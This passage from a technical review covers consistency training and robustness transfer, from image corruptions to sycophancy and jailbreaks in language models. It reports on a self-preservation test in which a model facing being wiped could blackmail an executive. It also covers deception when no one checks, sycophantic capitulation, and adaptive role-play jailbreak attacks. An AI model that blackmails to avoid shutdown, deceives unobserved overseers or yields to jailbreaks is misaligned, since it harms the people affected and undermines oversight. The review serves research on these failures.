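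Variety helped here, as it did for biasing cues. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger, looser changes to film reviews instead of minimal ones. In some settings, training on these reviews worked better than training on the human edits.

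Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. An edit that reverses the label breaks the old association of every word it leaves unchanged, but the words it adds can become new shortcuts. Hypotheses with a negation were already more likely to be contradictions in the original SNLI examples, and this association was even stronger in the edited set. Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Its accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary examples. On the test with "and false is not true", its accuracy was 49.6% and 57.5%, respectively.

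### Invariance without edited pairs

Sometimes edited pairs aren't available. It is hard, for instance, to change the sentiment of any given document automatically. Veitch and colleagues looked for a way to train the same invariance on ordinary data. Let Z be a property that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. Veitch and colleagues use the term *counterfactual invariance* for a predictor f whose output never changes when only Z changes:

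f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This is again the condition f(g(x)) = f(x), where the edit g changes Z and everything in the text that Z affects. Ordinary data can't show whether it holds, because each text exists in only one version. But it implies a statistical condition that we can check, which differs depending on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

*The label causes the text.* A critic decides on a rating and then writes a review to match. Suppose 80% of reviews of romances are positive, compared with 40% of reviews of horror films. A perfect classifier would match those rates, so its output would be correlated with genre. This isn't a fault, because changing only the genre of a review wouldn't change the output. Requiring equal rates of positive outputs for both genres would force the classifier to make mistakes. Instead, the output should be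 independent of genre *among reviews with the same label*.

*The text causes the label.* Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the task is to predict the votes without using the review's sentiment. Suppose books attract both happier reviewers and readers who vote more often, so that positive reviews get more votes for reasons unrelated to their content. If a predictor uses only the amount of detail in a review, for example, and detail is unrelated to sentiment, then its outputs should be unrelated to sentiment overall.

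Comparing reviews with the same number of votes would be misleading here. The positive ones are more often about books, whose readers vote readily, so they needed less detail to get there. The predictor would give them lower scores than the negative ones, although it ignores sentiment. (If the association instead comes from how someone selected the data, the comparison within labels can be right for this causal direction too.)

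Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty and tested both on BERT. In one experiment, where the label caused the text, they planted a meaningless marker in common words such as "the" and then reversed it. With the correct penalty, the reversal changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the wrong penalty, the figure was no lower than 2.8%, and achieving that reduced accuracy. In another experiment, where the label also caused the text, the model had to recognise clothing from product reviews. The wrong penalty made it *more* sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

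Even the correct condition doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because it constrains the distribution of outputs over many texts rather than the output for each text, and because some values of Z may be missing from the data. The method also requires someone to record Z, or a stand-in for it, for every training text, so it can't help with a cue that nobody has identified. If the edits are good, training on edited pairs teaches the invariance directly, without having to choose between the two conditions.

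### One kind of noise against another

There is more evidence on image classifiers, because a program can distort a picture in many ways without changing what it shows. Researchers often train a network on some distortions and test it on others.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as dog and car. A network trained on pictures with a single type of distortion consistently beat human observers on that distortion. But this training improved performance on other distortions in only a few cases, and it reduced performance on some.

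Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on images with either kind of noise scored close to chance on images with the other.

Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight conditions at once, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise each time. The networks became accurate on all eight but got only 11 to 14% right on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

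### Measuring the distance to a new distortion

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether training on altered images helps more with distortions that resemble the alterations. They trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple image changes, such as shifting the picture or altering its colours, and measured its errors on 15 other distortions.

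To measure similarity, they used the last hidden layer of a separate network trained only on ordinary pictures. They recorded how much a distortion shifts the activations there on average, then calculated

distance = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖ over all sampled training changes a,

where f(a) is the shift caused by one training change and f̄(c) is the average shift caused by the test distortion. The minimum means that only the most similar training change counts. This fits another of their results: a network that trained on a mixture of two distortions handled one of them well even when very few of its training pictures contained it.

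For 12 of the 15 distortions, a smaller distance was associated with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Some of the connections are easy to see in hindsight. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred, and training on shifts helped with motion blur even though no training picture had been put through a blur filter.

A method might therefore score well on the standard benchmark just because its edits happen to resemble the benchmark's distortions. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten distortions unlike those in the first. The two sets were about equally hard for a network with only standard training. The table gives error rates for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

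| Training method | Error on standard distortions (%) | Error on dissimilar distortions (%) | Gain over baseline: standard | Gain over baseline: dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple edits) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
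| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on the standard distortions. On distortions unlike the standard ones, Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. A broad set of edits is more likely to include something close to a new distortion.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) nevertheless describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to this problem that consistently improves robustness. The results of Mintun and colleagues are compatible with consistent improvement, since every method in the table did better than the baseline on both benchmarks.

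### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

The distortions so far were random. An *adversarial attack* searches for the distortion that most increases a particular network's error, and *adversarial training* trains the network on pictures distorted this way. The usual attack, L∞, can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) took networks trained this way and tested them against six other attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and warping.

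A network's score is its accuracy under an attack at six strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against that attack.

| Maximum strength of L∞ attacks in training | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
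| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At first, training against stronger L∞ attacks improves a network's protection against both L∞ and unforeseen attacks. Beyond a strength of about 8, it makes the network worse at handling the unforeseen attacks, although the network still handles them better than one without this training. A developer who tested only against L∞ would choose a strength of 16 and miss this decline.

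Training against a different attack, L2, which limits the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel, worked better against unforeseen attacks, with a best average score of 50.7. Training against both attacks took twice as much computing and raised this only to 50.9. Adding a second attack therefore helps little if it protects against much the same changes as the first. By contrast, AugMix, which uses no adversarial attacks, raised the average score of an ordinary ImageNet network from 13.2 to 23.2.

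*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training a model against warped pictures gave it little protection against other attacks and sometimes made it more vulnerable to them.

### Removing one of several shortcuts

A picture often contains more than one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found that methods for reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut could increase its apparent reliance on another. Their UrbanCars benchmark has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears alongside the car.

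Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an explanation based on a linear model. A classifier adds up evidence from the genuine feature and from each shortcut. If a feature agrees with the label with probability u in the training data, its strength is log(u/(1−u)). Suppose these are the probabilities for a picture of a car:

| Feature | Agrees with the label in training (%) | Strength |
|---|---|---|
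| The car itself | 90 | 2.20 |
| Background | 95 | 2.94 |
| Second object | 85 | 1.73 |

In one picture, the car and the second object point to the right label and the background points to the wrong one. The total is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.73, or about 1.0, so the classifier gets it right. Once the classifier has been trained to ignore the second object, using edits that replace it at random, the total for the same picture falls to 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.7, and the classifier gets it wrong.

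In this model, the training doesn't change the weight on the background, but it removes an effect of the second object that had accidentally cancelled some of the background's influence. The background therefore causes more errors, and anyone who measured only those errors would wrongly conclude that the training had made the classifier more dependent on the background.

The worst case, in which both shortcuts point the wrong way, still improves, with the total rising from about −2.5 to −0.7. Alavi proves that, in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of pictures, even if it lowers accuracy on some other group. Training doesn't always have to cover every shortcut, only enough of them that the genuine feature is stronger than all the remaining ones combined. If the training had removed the background's influence instead, the car (2.20) would outweigh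 the second object (1.73) in every case.

Alavi also calculates how many bad edits such training can tolerate. A bad edit accidentally changes the genuine feature but keeps the label. In the car example, when the edits cover only the background, the classifier stays right on every group as long as fewer than about 6% of them are bad. When the edits cover both shortcuts, the limit is 50%, so the training tolerates fewer bad edits when the list of shortcuts is incomplete.

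In simulations of the linear model, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of changes in accuracy. Alavi reports the same pattern in deep networks, including some trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts.

A similar effect could explain some of the results on biasing cues. BCT made Llama less likely to follow a planted answer but more likely to follow a wrong argument, and it may have done so by removing something that had limited the influence of wrong arguments. Nobody has tested this. The cues in those experiments appeared one at a time, so the limiting influence would have to come from within the model rather than from a second cue in the prompt.

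### Similar to the model, not to a person

Across these experiments, training on edits helped most when the test change resembled the edits. Training on insertions helped with insertions at test time, training on shifts helped with blur, and broad sets of edits transferred better than narrow ones. But similarity did not predict errors well for 3 of the 15 distortions that Mintun and colleagues tested, and training against L2 attacks improved robustness to warping and snow, which look nothing like those attacks.

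People also have trouble judging which cues are similar in the way that matters. The two kinds of noise that Geirhos and colleagues used look nearly identical to people, yet training on one gave almost no protection against the other. Moving a user's guess from before a question to after it seems trivial to a reader, but it removed most of ACT's benefit on Llama. Mintun and colleagues got useful predictions by measuring distance in a network's activations. One could try the same with a language model, but only for cues that someone can already write down.

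## Why does an invariance spread to some pressures and not to others?

For most of the image distortions, training helped more when the network represented the new distortion similarly to the changes used in training. A small calculation shows how the same idea could apply to cues, and why transfer might be helpful, absent or harmful. The calculation assumes a linear model, so it is only an illustration for language models, which are not linear.

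### Two cues in a linear model

Suppose a model's preference for the cued answer is a weighted sum of its internal features, v·x, and each cue adds a fixed vector to x. Cue 1 adds u₁ and cue 2 adds u₂, both of length 1. The cosine between them, r, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in partly opposite directions. Before training, the model is equally sensitive to both cues:

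v·u₁ = v·u₂ = b.

Training on cue 1 has to bring v·u₁ to zero. The smallest change to the weights that does this is to subtract b·u₁ from v. Gradient descent on cue 1 alone would end up in the same place, because each step moves v along u₁. The sensitivity to cue 2 is then

(v − b·u₁)·u₂ = b − b·r = b(1 − r).

| Cosine between the cues (r) | Sensitivity to cue 2 after training on cue 1 | Transfer |
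|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4b | Positive |
| 0 | b | None |
| −0.4 | 1.4b | Negative |

In the last case, the model's weight on u₁ had been cancelling part of cue 2's influence, and training removed that weight. Alavi's explanation of image shortcuts is much the same.

With several listed cues, training removes the model's sensitivity to their span, which is every direction formed by scaling and adding them. A new cue still influences the model only through the part that lies outside this span.

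For example, suppose a new cue has a cosine of 0.4 with each of two listed cues, and the model starts with sensitivity b to all three. Training the model to ignore one listed cue reduces its sensitivity to the new cue to 0.6b. If the two listed cues are at right angles, training on both reduces it to 0.2b. But if they are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.95, training on both reduces it only to 0.59b, so the second cue adds almost nothing.

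These cosines depend on how the model represents the cues, so a developer can't work them out by reading the prompts.

### Recognising the cue instead

A model could also satisfy the training without changing v at all. It could learn to detect cue 1 and cancel its effect:

output = v·x − b·d(x),

where d(x) is 1 if the prompt contains cue 1 and 0 if it doesn't. On every training pair, the output is then the same with and without cue 1, as it would be after subtracting b·u₁ from the weights. But the sensitivity to cue 2 is still b, however similar the two cues are, unless cue 2 also sets off the detector. Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear predictor, which is invariant only near its training data, is a more elaborate version of the same idea.

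In practice, detectors vary in how many cues they cover. One that detects only the exact words "I think the answer is B" would be nearly useless, while one that detects any attempt to suggest an answer would cover many unlisted cues. Both have the same training loss, so only tests on other cues can distinguish them.

An experiment by Gautam and colleagues suggests that the training method affects how broad the learned rule is. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model facts about a person, such as a birthplace, a hobby and a diet. Each fact is harmless, but after reading enough, the model may start to answer as that person. They trained the model on 200 examples with facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures.

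With the longest lists, the untrained model took on the identities of the harmful figures 93% of the time. After BCT, it never took on any of the 44 identities, and training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well. ACT was less consistent: it stopped the model from answering as Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Gaddafi, but the model still answered as Attila 100% of the time and as Genghis Khan 83%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the ACT model had learned to respond to ideological content, while the BCT model had learned not to adopt any persona from biographical facts. Each person's figure comes from only six answers, but the overall difference is large.

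### An attacker that adapts

BCT trains on a fixed set of responses, so it may encourage a model to memorise what the training prompts look like. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* argues that OPCT avoids this problem because the model keeps getting feedback on its own new responses. The paper tests both methods on jailbreaks that present a harmful request as a role-play or a fictional scenario.

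The first test used fixed jailbreaks of the same kind as the training data, but for new requests. The second used another language model, Qwen2.5 7B, as an attacker. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning against each defended model separately, rewarding it more for eliciting more harmful responses. The attacker could see the target's replies and revise its prompt for up to five rounds. It had eight sessions for each of 83 new requests, and an attack on a request counted as successful if any of the 40 attempts succeeded. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

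| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: BCT | Fixed: OPCT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract says BCT defended successfully in 87% of cases on average, but its introduction says the attacker succeeded in 87% of them. The detailed results show that the introduction is wrong. Attacks on the BCT models succeeded 9.6% of the time on average, so BCT blocked about 90%.

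BCT and OPCT look about equally good on fixed jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacker found weaknesses in the two Qwen3 models trained with BCT that hardly existed in the OPCT versions. One would expect this if BCT had partly taught the models to recognise the style of the training jailbreaks.

Extra training is another possible explanation for OPCT's better result. On Qwen3 4B, OPCT used eight responses per prompt and went through the data 18 times, while BCT used one response per prompt and went through it 5 times. A model could also do well on this test by refusing every role-play, including harmless ones.

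The perfect score for gpt-oss-20b after BCT means little, because the training badly damaged the model. Its accuracy on a maths test fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after BCT, but only to 88.4% after OPCT. OPCT did more damage to Qwen3 8B, whose accuracy on the same test fell from 80.8% to 59.2%, about as far as after BCT.

The attacks were also less inventive than a determined person's might be. The attacker started from examples of role-play and scenario jailbreaks, so the test mostly measures resistance to new versions of a known pressure.

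### From one kind of pressure to another

Gautam and colleagues also tested transfer between different kinds of pressure. They trained Gemma 3 27B against one pressure at a time and measured its response to four:

- *Sycophancy:* the user suggests a wrong answer.
- *Jailbreaks:* the test uses the harmful requests in ClearHarm.
- *Frustration:* the user rejects every answer for 20 turns, even if it is correct. Gemma's replies become increasingly distressed, and another model rates them from 0 to 10. The training target is a calm response to the original task.
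- *Prefill attacks:* the measure is how much a prewritten start to the response increases compliance with harmful requests.

Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy (BRR ratio) | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
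| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 (probably an error) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

BCT on jailbreaks reduced the influence of a user's guess by 58%, although the training data contained no such guesses. Gautam and colleagues emphasise this result most. They suggest that jailbreaks and users' guesses both use a confident but misleading context to make the model follow the wrong instruction, and that the model learned a more stable way to resist.

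However, the training did not make the model more resistant to jailbreaks on this test, where their success rate went from 0.49 to 0.51. If the model didn't acquire that resistance, it is hard to see how the resistance could have spread to sycophancy. The table also has no self-training control, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself, as it did in Chua and colleagues' experiment.

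The sycophancy figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. When Gautam and colleagues trained the same model with BCT on sycophancy itself, its BRR on new questions fell from 0.267 to 0.177, a ratio of 0.66. Training on jailbreaks would therefore have worked better against sycophancy than training on sycophancy did. For MLPCT, the same detailed results give a ratio of 0.15, not 0.04. The transfer may still be real, but someone should repeat the experiment with a control before relying on it.

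Frustration fell from 4.50 to 0.81 after BCT on jailbreaks, which is stronger evidence of transfer. A separate frustration experiment did include a control model, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, which scored 3.20 on the same measure. This model and the BCT model had different amounts of training, so the comparison is rough, but fine-tuning alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

All these results come from one model. In a post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" the strongest methods for the table and don't yet understand the transfer well.

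### Did training for calm make jailbreaks easier?

According to the table, BCT on frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues call this an example of negative transfer. The model had supposedly learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

But the appendix to the same paper gives 0.49 and 0.87 as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused* before and after training, which would be a large improvement. Shah's earlier account of the experiment, in *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, also describes the change as an increase in refusals. The refusal rate and the failure rate would be easy to mix up, because the untrained model refuses about half of these requests and so the two rates are nearly the same.

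The refusal reading is more likely because the appendix describes the test in detail, with 179 requests and results for several other methods, and treats the higher number as better throughout. On this reading, the entry in the table should be about 0.13. The control model refused 65% of the requests, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 16 points of the improvement and BCT for the other 22.

The post by Gautam and colleagues still describes the training as harmful, so the question isn't fully settled. Until it is, this result shouldn't count as evidence that training a model to resist one pressure makes it less resistant to another.

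### Do the pressures call for the same correction?

Gautam and colleagues conclude that consistency training transfers between two pressures when they require the same correction, and can backfire when they require opposite ones. Shah hypothesizes instead that in each case something in the context pushes the model away from its usual behaviour as an assistant, and that training teaches it to keep that behaviour.

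The two hypotheses make different predictions about frustration and jailbreaks. A model that learns to keep engaging should refuse fewer harmful requests, while one that learns to keep its usual behaviour should refuse more, because that behaviour includes refusing. The refusal figures favour Shah's hypothesis here.

Another apparent conflict between corrections in the table probably has a different cause. Training with MLPCT on sycophancy raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91, but when Gautam and colleagues trained the same model with MLPCT on frustration itself, the score also rose, to 5.87. Since the method made frustration worse even when the training was meant to reduce it, the first increase doesn't show that sycophancy and frustration need opposite corrections.

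ACT and AttCT also made frustration worse. The clean prompt contains only the original task, with nothing corresponding to the model's rejected answers or the user's replies, so the training target for these methods is poorly defined.

BCT on frustration raised the BRR for wrong arguments by 14.4 points, which is better evidence for the idea of conflicting corrections. Shah suggests that the model learned to engage with other points of view when it should have pushed back. Engaging was right for a user who keeps saying "try again" without giving a reason, but not for a user with a misleading argument.

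The results for personas are harder to explain. Gautam and colleagues gave the frustration-trained model facts about one of five people, such as Mao or Genghis Khan, and rated its answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers. When the facts came before the question, BCT raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5, mostly because of Hitler. When the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, with a drop for all five people. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 67.8, so it accounts for about a third of the drop. (Shah's earlier account reports no significant change when the facts came last.)

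The facts shouldn't affect the answer in either position, so the right correction is the same in both. Gautam and colleagues suggest that facts placed after the question act as an instruction to play a role, and that the model had learned to cooperate with such instructions. That may be true, but it would have been hard to predict from a description of the two attacks. As in Gupta and colleagues' experiments with users' guesses, changing the position had a surprisingly large effect.

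"The same correction" is also vague. Every pressure in the table calls for the same correction if that means responding as if the pressure were absent, but refusing a request and calmly continuing with a maths problem are very different behaviours. The hypothesis can only predict transfer if someone decides in advance how broadly to describe the correction.

### Two tests that resisted

Gautam and colleagues list two tests on which none of the consistency methods they tried worked. One is the persona test with the facts after the question. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT barely changed the score, and BCT lowered it.

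The other is a sycophancy test from Anthropic, which measures how often a model agrees with the user's views on politics, philosophy and language research. A rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy. The table compares this rate with how much a user's guess affects a model's answers to new multiple-choice questions, for five models trained with ACT on such guesses.

| Model | BRR for a user's guess, before (%) | After ACT | Agreement with the user's views, before (%) | After ACT |
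|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 | 2.1 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 | 0.6 | 91.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 0.2 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 | 1.5 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 | 1.1 | 87.7 | 79.1 |

ACT almost completely removed the influence of a guess, but the models still agreed with the user's views most of the time. People would call both behaviours sycophancy, yet the invariance to guesses barely extended to the user's views.

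The one exception was Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced its agreement rate from 91.7% to 46.2%, although it reduced the influence of a user's guess by only a third. On the other four models, BCT lowered agreement by 1 to 5 points. Gautam and colleagues don't explain the exception, but it shows that agreement can fall a lot without a large reduction in the influence of guesses.

### What changes inside the model

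To explain transfer with the linear picture, one would need to know which directions inside the model the training changes. Gautam and colleagues looked for these in Gemma 3 4B. They ran the original model and the four trained versions on the same 300 sycophancy prompts, then calculated the average change in activations:

Δ = average of [h_trained(x) − h_original(x)].

Here h is a vector of activations at the last token of prompt x. For each method, Δ is the direction in which training moved the model.

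ACT, AttCT and MLPCT moved the model's activations in similar directions. At a middle layer, the average cosine between these directions was about 0.75 for the attention output and 0.79 for the MLP output. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce this shared direction. BCT's direction was almost at right angles to the other three at that layer, and its cosine with them was between −0.22 and −0.45 at a later layer.

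The attention steps and MLPs add their outputs to the *residual stream*, the activations that carry information from layer to layer. Gautam and colleagues took questions that the ACT-trained model got right but the original model got wrong by following the user. When they copied the trained model's residual stream activation at one late layer into the original model, it answered 78% of these questions correctly. Much of what ACT changes is therefore present at that layer.

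A shared direction could also explain why combining methods rarely helped. Gautam and colleagues trained three models with pairs of methods from ACT, AttCT and MLPCT, either together or one after the other. The combinations rarely beat the better of the two methods on its own.

The evidence that BCT works differently is less convincing. In the paper's main sycophancy results, BCT had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B, whose BRR went from 0.520 to 0.524. If the analysis used the same trained model, it compared one ineffective method with three effective ones, and there would be no reason to expect similar directions.

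The earlier finding by Irpan and colleagues doesn't have this problem. Their version of BCT reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B but increased the distance between the model's activations on clean and wrapped prompts. This might happen if the model had learned to recognise the cue and correct for it, because it would need to represent the cue clearly. But training could also push the activations apart in ways unrelated to recognition, so the increase isn't proof.

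Results are mixed on whether ACT transfers better than BCT to new cues. One might expect it to if BCT teaches recognition and ACT removes the cue's internal effect. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, ACT did better than BCT on the held-out cues for Llama but worse for Gemma, and BCT transferred much better between personas.

One reason may be that many of a cue's effects on a model's activations don't affect its behaviour. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several kinds of jailbreak and recorded the activations of three models. The jailbreaks drew attention away from the request and changed the activations substantially, but by about the same amount whether the model then complied or refused. If a method tries to remove all of these changes, much of what it removes may have no effect on the answer.

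In the linear picture, predicting transfer would require measuring the cosine between the directions for different cues or pressures. None of these experiments does this, because they compare different methods trained on the same cue. Gupta and colleagues come closer with their finding that four kinds of biasing cue pass through largely the same attention heads, but that finding doesn't cover jailbreaks or frustration.

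### Is sycophancy one behaviour?

Transfer between forms of sycophancy would be less surprising if the forms had a common cause. Two studies from October 2026 looked for causes by testing models at different stages of training. Pretraining on a large collection of documents produces a *base model*, which has learned to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example conversations and on people's preferences between responses.

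Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models from five families. They distinguish *deference*, in which a claim in the original prompt sways the model, from *capitulation*, in which the model gives up its own answer after the user objects.

They found that every base model was already more influenced by a professor than by a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between pairs of suggestions, the suggestion that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on its released version. Part of the effect doesn't depend on anyone making a claim, since a sentence that merely mentioned one of the options had at least half as much influence as a professor who endorsed it.

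With capitulation, by contrast, base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every post-trained model gave them up more often. A reply that named another answer had a larger effect. The sentence "I think the answer is B" changed between 12% and 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply.

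*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 model versions from 30 lines of development and reached a partly different conclusion. Huang and Cai showed each model a short account of something a person had done and a verdict that the act was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the verdict themselves but presented it as the model's own, then had the user disagree with it.

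In most model lines, deference and capitulation appeared before post-training. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, for example, an opposing opinion increased how often the model abandoned its verdict by 24 percentage points. Soon after the developers added instruction data to the pretraining mix, the increase was 59 points. In Apertus 8B, the main increase came later, during fine-tuning.

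The disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. Yao and colleagues mostly used factual questions with four options and let the models give the first answer, whereas Huang and Cai used moral questions with two options and supplied the first answer. A model may be more likely to abandon an answer it didn't choose. Yao and colleagues also note that their base models gave in much more often on questions with only two options.

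Even if deference and capitulation have separate origins, training against one can reduce the other. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, using BCT to train GPT-3.5 to ignore users' guesses also made it much less likely than the control to change its answer after "Are you sure?" A behaviour's origin is therefore a poor guide to whether an invariance will spread to it.

### Firmer answers can look like transfer

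Yao and colleagues also separate two reasons why a model might keep its answer. The cue may have little influence on the model, or the model may already have been very sure of its answer. Suppose the correct answer leads the user's guess by 2 in log-odds, and adding the guess to the prompt reduces this lead by 2.3, so the model switches to the guess. If training doubles the lead to 4 without changing the influence of the guess, the model keeps its answer. It will also resist every other cue that reduces the lead by less than 4, including cues that nobody has listed.

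Counting changed answers would show excellent transfer, even though the model is as easily influenced as before. For the same reason, the model would be more likely to keep its wrong answers when given good corrections. Post-training has a similar effect. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it made the models' leads 2 to 20 times as large. Most experiments on held-out cues count changed answers, so larger leads could explain some of the transfer they report. Measuring how far each cue moves the log-odds before and after consistency training would help test this.

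Certainty protects a model's answers much less in a conversation. When the user replied with a different answer, the post-trained OLMo 2 gave up every one of the answers it had been most certain of, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters. A model that seems to resist unlisted cues because it has become more certain may still change its answer as soon as the user disagrees.

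### Different models yield on different questions

Huang and Cai also found that the pattern of which questions a model yields on forms mostly during post-training. They predicted this pattern for the released version of Tülu 3 8B, after accounting for how the models answer without pressure. Using an earlier version from the same post-training process as the predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%.

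Two models with the same base and similar average scores can therefore be vulnerable on different questions. This may be one reason the ranking of cues by transfer changed so much between GPT-3.5, Gemma and Llama, although Huang and Cai didn't study consistency training. It also means a developer who finds good transfer in one model should test for it again in the next, even if both come from the same base.

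## Does the training reach new forms of manipulation and pressures to deceive?

Most of the tests so far use a single message to push a model towards a wrong answer. Users can also manipulate a model over a whole conversation by repeating an objection, flattering it or appealing to its sympathy. A model's situation can give it a reason to deceive people even when nobody is trying to manipulate it, for example if an honest report would get it shut down.

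In short tests, training models to resist one social pressure has made them somewhat more resistant to others, but there is very little evidence on whether this lasts through a long conversation. For deception, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that training on scenarios similar to its tests improved scores on those tests but not on broader audits. Training on ethical advice improved both.

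### What would the clean response be?

When a user manipulates a model, a developer can usually construct a clean prompt by removing the manipulation. Suppose a model has answered that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, and the user insists five times that it's Venus. The developer can delete the five objections and use the model's answer to the original question as the training target. The same method works for praise or a plea to agree, except that a good response may also need to acknowledge the user's feelings.

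A reason to deceive is harder to remove. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. If a developer deletes this information, the model no longer has to decide whether to blackmail him, so its response won't show how it should behave when it does. The developer could delete only the goal, but the response would then be a good training target only if the model behaves well without that goal.

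Apparent lack of oversight is easier to handle, at least in principle. A developer can write two versions of a task, only one of which mentions that someone will check the work, and train the model to behave in both as it does when it expects a check. This again assumes that the model behaves well when it expects one.

### From claims of authority to other social pressures

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models to resist claims of authority. In one example, the model gets a passage of evidence for or against a universal basic income and has to say whether governments should introduce one. The user supports the policy and claims to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

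As in consistency training, the reference is the model's own response without the user's opinion. But Mohsin and colleagues set two conditions:

response(pressure, evidence) = response(no pressure, evidence)
response(pressure, evidence for) ≠ response(pressure, evidence against)

The equation is the usual invariance condition. The inequality rules out a model that resists pressure by giving the same answer whatever the evidence. Training began with fine-tuning on the reference responses, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward for meeting both conditions.

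The transfer test used three pressures absent from the training data. The table shows how often each model followed a wrong suggested answer, how often it gave in when the user asked "Are you sure?", and how much more positive its feedback was when the user claimed to have written the text.

| Model | Wrong suggestion, before (%) | After | "Are you sure?", before (%) | After | Extra praise, before (points) | After |
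|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1 | 61.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3 | 64.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4 | 53.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8 | 58.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

The largest drop was about 16 points, for wrong suggestions, but the models still followed more than half of them. The models rarely gave in to "Are you sure?" even before training, so they had little room to improve on that test.

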